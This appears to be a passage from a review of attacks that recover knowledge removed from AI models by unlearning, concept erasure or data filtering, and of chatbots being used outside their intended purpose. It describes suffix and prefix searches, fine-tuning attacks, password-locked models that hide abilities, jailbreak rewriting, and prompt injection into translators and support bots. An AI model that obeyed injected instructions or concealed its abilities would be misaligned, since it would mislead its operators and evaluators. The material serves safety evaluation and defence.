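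The main experiment used a LLaVA-1.5 model that had unlearned information about certain people through gradient ascent. On multiple-choice questions about those people, the original model scored 43.5%, the unlearned model 40.2%, and the unlearned model with the suffix 42.5%. The recovery fraction is about 0.7, but unlearning had lowered the score by only 3.3 points. On fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy fell much further, from 25.7% to 14.5%. The suffix raised it to only 17.7%, a recovery fraction of 0.28.

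The researchers found the suffix using questions about other people, so it can't contain the forgotten facts. But it raised fill-in-the-blank accuracy about as much for people the model wasn't supposed to forget (3.2 points) as for the forgotten people (3.1 points). The suffix may therefore have repaired some of the general damage from gradient ascent without specifically helping the model recall the forgotten facts.

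### Erased styles and objects in image generators

Developers also try to remove concepts from image generators, such as a living artist's style or sexual content. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, guided by vectors computed from the prompt. Concept erasure retrains the generator so that a phrase naming the concept produces something else.

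An attacker with full access can look for a different vector that still leads to the erased concept. The attacker takes a few example pictures, adds noise ε to them, and adjusts a single word vector v to minimise

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, v)‖²,

where x_t is the noisy picture at step t and ε_θ is the frozen generator's estimate of the noise. A v that makes the estimates accurate will also tend to produce similar pictures from scratch. The vector needn't be anywhere near those of the artist's name, which is where erasure does most of its work.

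Łucki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that the leading erasure methods had separated concepts from their usual prompts but left the concepts in the generator.

Learned vectors alone can't prove that a generator retained what was erased. The procedure for learning them, textual inversion, began as a way to teach a generator something new, such as what a user's own dog looks like. If a vector can introduce a dog that wasn't in the training data, it might also supply an erased style from the example pictures. A fair test would repeat the procedure on a generator that was never trained on the artist's work and compare the results. Simple objects and broad styles need this control most, because a generator can probably assemble them from other things it has learned.

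### Does recovery mean the knowledge was never removed?

Recovering an answer shows that a model kept the knowledge only if the answer couldn't have come from the input, the search or luck. Diamant and colleagues argue that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it, and Rybak and colleagues make the same argument about prompts. Chen and colleagues provide a counterexample, because they forced random strings out of their models.

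The most practical safeguard is to test a prompt on questions that weren't used to find it. Specifying the right answers to six four-option questions takes 12 bits, while specifying them for 1,273 questions takes about 2,500. Łucki and colleagues fitted their prefix to six questions, so it can't have picked up the answers to the rest from those six. A prompt could still succeed by luck, so the table also shows whether every model had the same number of attempts.

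| Test | Search kept apart from the answers it had to recover | Same number of attempts for each model | Same attack on a model that never learned the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, Harry Potter | Yes | No | No |
| Łucki and colleagues, prefix | Yes, except for six questions | Yes | No |
| Diamant and colleagues, school biology examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rybak and colleagues, rewordings | No | No | No |
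| Peleg and colleagues, suffix | No | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues, vectors for each answer | No | Yes | Yes |

The prefixes and the school biology examples provide the strongest evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind, but they lack a comparison with a model that never learned the material. An input can raise a test score without bringing back any particular fact. Some of the unlearned models seem to have given the same letter every time. A prefix that got such a model to use the answer options again might let it rule out a few wrong answers using general biology and score well above 25%. This probably doesn't explain all of SimNPO's rise to 60.1%, which is only nine points below the original model's score, but it could explain part of it. Measuring how much would require a model that never learned the material.

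## Comparisons with fine-tuning and with models that never learned the task

A developer who tests an unlearned model only with prompts could release a model that is less safe than it looks, because a little fine-tuning may restore knowledge that no prompt recovers. The danger grows as open models improve. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models that people have altered, reports that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

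### The same models attacked both ways

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each, and added one published model, for 65 in total. On every model they tried five attacks that change only the text of the prompt and six "tampering" attacks that change the weights or the signals inside the network. Each attack had to apply the same change to every question, so it couldn't simply force one particular answer.

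The table shows WMDP biology scores for the best version of each of five of the methods. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the internal vectors for hazardous text to right angles with their original directions. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attacks on its weights.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction, prompt | Recovery fraction, tampering |
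|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Tampering with the model recovered nine-tenths of the knowledge that representation rerouting had hidden, although the method looks excellent when tested with prompts alone. Prompts produced only small gains, and even these are doubtful evidence of recovered knowledge, because the best prompt also added five points to the score of the original model, which had no lost knowledge to recover.

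The fine-tuning attacks took very little training. They used at most 128 texts and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The texts were biology papers, so the model may have learned a few answers from them, but it could hardly have learned most of the answers to a 1,273-question test from so few papers.

Only TAR held up, but its model was barely usable. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, while the original model scored 7.8.

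A model's resistance to prompts is therefore very weak evidence that it will resist fine-tuning. It is safer to infer resistance to prompts from resistance to fine-tuning. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack, and on 60 of them it did at least as well as an unpublished attack from the UK AI Security Institute. But hardly any usable model resisted fine-tuning, so these experiments couldn't really test that inference.

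Gains from milder tampering were a better predictor of gains from prompts. Pruning the network, fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles and perturbing its internal signals all tended to produce larger gains on models where prompts also gained more. One of these attacks perturbs the vectors entering the network, much as a soft prompt does, so an attacker with full access could do some of this "tampering" through inputs alone.

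Weak searches may explain part of the gap. Che and colleagues used the ordinary gradient search for prompts rather than the enhanced search of Łucki and colleagues, which had recovered 70% of the accuracy that RMU hid in another model.

### When five samples were enough

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did include the enhanced search in *Beyond forgetting*. They made Zephyr-7B forget by adding a fixed direction to its internal vectors for hazardous text. The direction was either random or one linked in the model to a concept such as truthfulness. They then attacked the resulting models by optimising a prefix, fine-tuning on five samples, and removing the added direction while the model ran. The original model scored 63.9% on the biology questions.

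| Direction added | No attack | Prefix | Five biology samples | Five cybersecurity samples | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 30.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

With the random direction, fine-tuning on five biology samples recovered 87% of the lost accuracy, while the prefix recovered 9%. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples worked almost as well. Those samples can't have taught the model any virology, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

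Fine-tuning on five samples wasn't always enough. It did almost nothing for the sentiment model and lowered the score of the truthfulness model, which the prefix raised slightly. On the refusal model, the prefix beat fine-tuning on the cybersecurity samples by 13 points. So if one quick round of fine-tuning shows no recovery, a developer can't assume that prompts will fail too. In further tests with 5 to 1,000 samples, Dang and colleagues report full recovery from a small number of relevant samples. Unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

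### Models with a known hidden ability

With the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, there is no doubt that the skill was there before any fine-tuning. To build such a model, they train a strong one on two sets of examples:

(x, weak answer) and (password + x + password, strong answer),

where x is a problem. For programming, a 7-billion-weight model learned to imitate the poor code of a 1-billion-weight model unless it saw the password. The ability is certainly present, because typing the password brings it out.

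On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning the locked models on one good worked solution, without the password, was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others.

Fine-tuning also failed in some cases, which shows that it can underestimate an ability known to exist. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, models fine-tuned on reference explanations never matched their performance with the password, although they came very close when trained on explanations written by the strong model they had originally imitated. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, did poorly in mathematics when the locked model started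 out so weak that it rarely solved anything.

The locks were also fairly shallow, because most came from a short round of extra training. On a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn against using locked models to test prompt-based methods or to compare them with fine-tuning. They made no special effort to have the models resist jailbreaks, so a prompt that unlocked one might fail on a model whose developer had trained it to resist such prompts.

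### Models trained without the data

Developers can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. This is appealing if models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the collection. A less strict version kept flagged documents that a trained classifier judged harmless in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model and did no visible harm to general knowledge.

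They then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Because those articles don't teach hazardous biology, the circuit-broken models must still have contained that knowledge.

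O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about $50. Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

*Deep Ignorance* also shows that a model can score well above chance on WMDP without knowing the answers, since always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. An attack that only taught an unlearned model to prefer long answers could therefore appear to recover about half of what the model had lost. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

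The filtered models provide much of the control that was missing from the tests on unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues trained perturbations of the models' internal signals on 32 questions and tested them on others. The perturbations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but failed when the models couldn't see the options together, so the attack had probably taught them how to take the test. An attacker who controls only inputs can't perturb internal signals directly, but an optimised prefix could have a similar effect.

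### How well the resistance holds up

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering is what made these models slow to relearn. In each attention head, they multiplied the weights that produce the query vector q by a number α, and divided the weights that produce the key vector k by the same number. The attention score is unchanged, because

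(αq) · (k/α) = q · k,

so the model gives the same answer to every prompt. Fine-tuning behaves differently, however. Under plain gradient descent, the effective step size is divided by α² for the query weights and multiplied by α² for the key weights. With α at 8, that is a factor of 64 each way.

They fine-tuned the published filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
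|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled with α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled with α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the weights, which takes a single pass over them, removed a good part of the advantage. But Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance is an artefact of how the weights are written down seems too strong. Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training data but only about three-fifths of it on new data, which is the better measure of what a model has learned. The comparison also rests on only three runs of each, all far shorter than the 10,000-step attacks.

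The rescaling also shows that, at least in principle, an input-only test cannot measure how quickly a model with public weights would relearn a task. Two models can answer every possible prompt identically and still relearn at quite different speeds.

Other experiments from 2026 also found that filtering works better on larger models, but got different results on how hard it is to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Undoing this took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. When they removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues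 had, it took only 1.5 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering weaker still. Their filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Measuring recovery by text prediction may explain much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can predict medical prose better by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. Glarou and Jaggi then added a step of gradient ascent on the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training. This raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.1 million. After the attack, though, the model answered medical questions no worse than one trained with word-by-word filtering.

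Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with up to 3 billion weights. This did more damage to larger models' performance on viruses, and the damage cost more to repair, though never more than about $80. None of these models is larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and all are much smaller than the best open models, so it isn't known whether the cost would keep rising with size.

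### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

Filtering has a much simpler weakness, which an attacker can exploit without access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this by leaving models unable to use the answer even when it was in the prompt. No defence, alone or combined, held against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

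Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a prompt like this supplies the capability, as a French–English dictionary does. The filtered models could already read, and the abstract gave them the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the abstract could also read it, so the model may not add much. They also see an advantage for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could keep sensitive facts in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted customers.

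Filtering training data seems to be a poor way to prevent behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and a prompt full of examples could still make the models misbehave. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

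Complex skills are harder to judge. Rathi and Radford's filtered chat models repeated medical terms from the questions but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Those questions included the terms but not the facts, so the results don't show what a fuller prompt could do. The open-book questions included the facts, but answering them took little more than finding the right sentence. Neither test required a model to combine many unfamiliar facts over several steps, as planning an experiment does. Maiwald and colleagues think examples in the input might restore some of what their protein models lost, perhaps with fewer resources than fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

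Evidence from other studies is limited and mixed. A small transformer could not be taught to count repeated digits with learned prefixes, but an untrained one could be taught to predict coin flips with six learned vectors. The natural next experiment is to give a filtered model several textbook chapters, then test it on problems whose answers aren't in those chapters. Other researchers could run this experiment because O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models.

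## Deployed services used outside their purpose

Unlike the filtered models in those experiments, which lacked facts, a company's chatbot usually runs on a general language model that can do far more than the company wants. A ticket-booking chatbot, for example, can write a poem unless somebody prevents it, whereas a programmer would have to add code for a traditional booking program to do the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Jailbreak* that this has changed the application developer's job from building abilities to restricting them.

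A developer can create such an application with little more than a description of it. One travel assistant's two-sentence instructions tell the model to give tourists practical plans and to keep a warm and friendly tone. They don't tell it to refuse requests for computer code.

Zhang and colleagues express the developer's aim as a probability. Let M be the general model, C the constraints the developer adds, and T the set of tasks the application is for. Then

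P_M((a, t) | C)

is the probability that the application completes task t when a user submits input a. It should be above zero for the tasks in T and zero for every other task, whatever the input. Instructions alone can't quite achieve that. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, so an instruction can make an out-of-scope answer very unlikely but not impossible, and the user can keep trying different inputs.

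### Tests on 199 popular applications

Zhang and colleagues gathered 2024 metadata on 807,207 applications from four platforms: OpenAI's GPT store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder, and Poe, which offers models from many companies. They could also read the developers' instructions for 11,176 AgentBuilder applications, and 43.41% of those applications had instructions that set no limit on what the application may do.

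The true share is probably higher. A language model counted the limits, and in one published example it counted as a limit an instruction about what to tell cruise customers when tickets have sold out. That instruction wouldn't stop anyone from asking the cruise assistant for legal advice.

The researchers then tested the 50 most popular applications on each platform, except for one that was no longer available. They sent each application ordinary tasks from other categories, such as law, shopping and programming, and ten common-knowledge questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. They also sent malicious requests, first in plain words and then rewritten with published jailbreak techniques. GPT-4o judged the replies, and volunteers agreed with 283 of the 300 judgments they checked.

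| Number of applications | GPT store | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| Answered common-knowledge questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 |
| Did tasks from 15 or more categories | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 |
| Did a malicious task, plain request | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Did a malicious task, rewritten request | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 |

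The study's headline figure, 89.45%, represents the 178 applications in the last row, each of which completed at least one malicious task after rewriting. The abstract describes the figure as if it also covered applications that do tasks from many categories. Counting applications that did either would give at least 181 across the four platforms, because in the GPT store 49 applications did tasks from 15 or more categories and 46 did a malicious task.

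The 178 are also better evidence about the general models than about the limits developers put on them. The general model's own safety training is mainly what blocks malicious requests. All the GPT store applications used the same model, and 60% of them complied with only one of the rewritten versions, the same one each time. The study doesn't report sending the same requests to the bare models, which would have shown how much difference the applications' own instructions made.

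The 144 applications (72.36%) that did tasks from 15 or more categories in response to ordinary requests are more relevant for judging scope limits. However, some of them may not have been exceeding their purpose, because the study gave every application a single category. A general-purpose assistant would therefore count as a failure for doing what its developer intended.

Seventeen applications carried out malicious tasks without any rewriting. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the developers' instructions were the cause, and tested this on applications they had built themselves. They found that a developer's instruction never to refuse a user could override the general model's safeguards.

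Platforms can also add abilities that a developer didn't ask for. The GPT store gave applications web search and image generation by default, and its applications did much better than others at weather and image tasks. On AgentBuilder, 117 applications, including one for divorce counselling, had a map tool that they didn't need.

### Translators that answer questions

In January 2025, a threatened US ban on TikTok sent more than three million English-speaking users to Rednote, a Chinese social media app also known as Xiaohongshu. Rednote launched a translator powered by a language model on 18 January. Two days later, TechNode's *Xiaohongshu rolls out AI-powered translation feature, likely using GPT-4* (2025) reported that users had added an instruction to a phrase and received both the translation and a reply to the instruction. The reply identified the model as GPT-4. Rednote hadn't confirmed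 this, and a model's statement about its own identity isn't reliable.

Most people were playing with the translator. In *Machine Translation in the Wild*, Sui He (2026) examined a random sample of 136 comments in which users had tried it. They entered greetings, slang, Morse code and classical Chinese, and only a small number gave it instructions. Rednote later restricted this, but it isn't public how it did so or how well the restriction works.

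Google had the same problem after it moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, an added instruction could make the service answer a question instead of translating it, and one experienced jailbreaker got instructions for making drugs and malware. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, a first-hand account, found the effect inconsistent, with some tests working only half the time. If its title is right, Google had fine-tuned the model for translation and the model kept its general abilities. But the writer ran the tests on one day from one location and didn't know which model Google was using.

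Shopping and business chatbots have also answered questions outside their purpose. The Information reported that Sierra, which supplies the chatbot for the clothing company Gap, apologised after someone got the bot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. One of the outlet's reporters then asked the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20, and it recommended two to three bottles.

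### Chipotle's support chatbot, March to June 2026

The restaurant chain Chipotle has had a chatbot called Pepper since 2020. In March 2026, a viral LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda appeared to show it answering coding questions. Hooda runs Docket, which sells tools for testing chatbots, and so had a commercial interest in the subject. On 24 March, CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that Chipotle had already fixed the problem.

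Chipotle's external communications manager, Sally Evans, told CIO.com that "the viral post was Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (CIO.com, 9 April 2026) reports her denial and treats the Chipotle example as unconfirmed. The person who seemed to have posted it first hadn't replied to messages, and Evans didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use. If Evans was right, Pepper had no coding ability to restrict, and Chipotle had nothing to fix.

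In early June, two developers went much further than asking Pepper a few questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (4 June) reported that Maksim Soltan had found a way to use Pepper from other software, and that Rob Dezendorf had then made it the model behind a coding assistant called ChipotlAI Max. It also reported that Chipotle quickly changed the service to stop this. On 5 June, Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quoted the project's page, which described Pepper as "still live", though the developers may have written that before the change.

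These accounts can't all be right, unless Chipotle replaced the software behind Pepper between April and June. A chatbot that can't write code couldn't have powered a coding assistant, and Chipotle would have had little reason to block one. So the June events make the company's statement about what Pepper could do harder to believe. They don't show that the March post was genuine, since someone could fake a picture of a chatbot doing something it can really do. Gizmodo also doesn't report trying the coding assistant.

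The evidence about Amazon is firmer. Social media users showed one of its customer service bots writing a short program and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com reproduced the behaviour.

Gizmodo asked lawyers whether ChipotlAI Max broke the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime attorney, thought it very unlikely, because the chatbot was open to the public and nobody had guessed a password. He compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese at Costco. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, thought Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use but would struggle to quantify the damage. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots, because it could help to prove intent. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal."

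### How much it matters

Off-purpose requests can be expensive because they tend to be long. Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that a question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens and a request for code more than 2,000. If a share p of conversations uses k times as many tokens as the rest, those conversations account for

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

of the total. With 5% of conversations using ten times as many tokens, that is 0.5/1.45, or about a third. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly estimated that 5–8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the cost. But the 5% is a supposition, and neither Kale nor Gogia offers a measurement of how much traffic is really off-purpose.

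Other analysts doubt that companies need to worry. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would use a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale answered that free accounts have limits that many company chatbots lack. Nader Henein of Gartner pointed out that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models, so extra use wouldn't cost them much. An opinion piece the next day, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggested that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers.

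St-Maurice also warned that, beyond the cost, a chatbot that will write code may perform other unintended tasks, which is a more serious concern if it can issue refunds or look up accounts.

These cases are limited evidence about reprogramming. People asked for what they wanted in ordinary language, sometimes with an added instruction, and the services had weak limits on scope or none. The general models behind the services already had the abilities, so the cases don't show whether inputs can recover a suppressed task or supply an absent one. ChipotlAI Max resembles the captcha-solving scheme that Elsayed and colleagues imagined in 2018, but unlike the laboratory attacks on commercial image services, it needed no learned program.

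Public cases are also a poor guide to which methods people use, because people who post screenshots want attention, while those with a dependable supply of free computing have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Stricter instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what it mustn't do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building pairs of applications on all four platforms. In each pair, one application used a real developer's unrestricted instructions, and the other used an improved version with explicit limits, modelled on a well-designed application. They repeated the procedure five times.

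The improved instructions reduced the number of out-of-scope tasks the applications carried out by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and model. In the best case, an AgentBuilder application went from doing 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to three. A fall from 19 types to 18 would be a 5.3% reduction. The same limits worked much less well with Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model from Anthropic, than with Baidu's Wenxin.

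A developer therefore can't judge a set of instructions by reading them, and would need to repeat the tests after switching models. The reported reductions also don't show how well the limits hold against someone who rewrites a refused request, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the stricter applications refused legitimate requests.

### Checking the topic

Another option is to check each request before answering it. Some of the 199 applications did this, including one on Coze that responded only to questions related to self-driving tours. Zhang and colleagues found that topic checks helped somewhat, but some applications that had them still did tasks from many other categories. They attribute this to the language model doing the check itself, which means a prompt can override the check in the same way as the model's other instructions. A request can also mention the right topic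 and still ask for something else.

Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these checks, and false alarms could easily be a bigger problem for a business than off-topic use. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations are off-topic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would block 45 off-topic conversations and about 48 legitimate ones, because legitimate conversations are far more common. A stricter classifier would catch more off-topic use but also turn away more customers.

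The experts CIO.com interviewed suggested several alternatives, all with drawbacks. A second language model could review each request, but that uses extra tokens and may slow the reply. Running the review alongside the main model would reduce the delay. A cap on answer length would make long programs harder to get, but users could ask for them in pieces. Customers with complicated questions might also get incomplete answers. Kale favours monitoring whole sessions for behaviour that doesn't look like a support query.

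Kate Leggett of Forrester suggests replacing the general model with a small one trained for a particular business, though Leggett calls this the most expensive option. The chatbot might then be unable to write code, rather than just not intended for it, which would leave users much less to misuse.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

Some chatbots can use tools that send payments, issue refunds or change records. The model proposes an action, such as a refund of a certain amount to a certain account, and ordinary software carries it out. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three widely used toolkits for building such systems: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether a particular account or amount is permitted before the tool runs.

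Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a conventional program that sits between the model and its tools. It goes through a fixed series of checks:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be ones the operator has approved.
3. Any payment must be within a set limit.
4. Where an action needs protection against accidental repetition, the request must come with a trusted key.

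ScopeGate refuses the action if any check fails or causes an error. The operator must write the rules without using any of the model's output, because an attacker who can influence the model could otherwise influence the rules too.

In a simulated payment system, text imitating a business email fraud led two language models to attempt an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, but ScopeGate blocked every payout. It also blocked all 48 attempts in a fixed set of bypasses, and all 29 unauthorised attempts by another language model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again.

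An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount, because a simple test for amounts above the limit doesn't catch it. External checks are only as good as their code, but a programmer can find and fix a fault like this one. The evidence on false alarms is limited. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten harmless actions, but a system that wrongly refuses a quarter of harmless actions would still pass a test that small about 6% of the time.

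ScopeGate also can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund that the rules allow, and it doesn't restrict what the model writes. It would not have stopped Pepper or Amazon's bot from producing code, because the code was part of the reply.

The closest equivalent for text is to restrict what users can ask for. One Coze application in the study gave a ten-question IQ test and made users follow its steps, while one on Poe produced an image whatever the user typed. Applications like these, and some with topic checks, failed to answer the common-knowledge questions and rarely if ever did tasks outside their category. A company could build its support chatbot the same way, with a menu of orders, refunds and opening hours, but it would lose most of a language model's flexibility.
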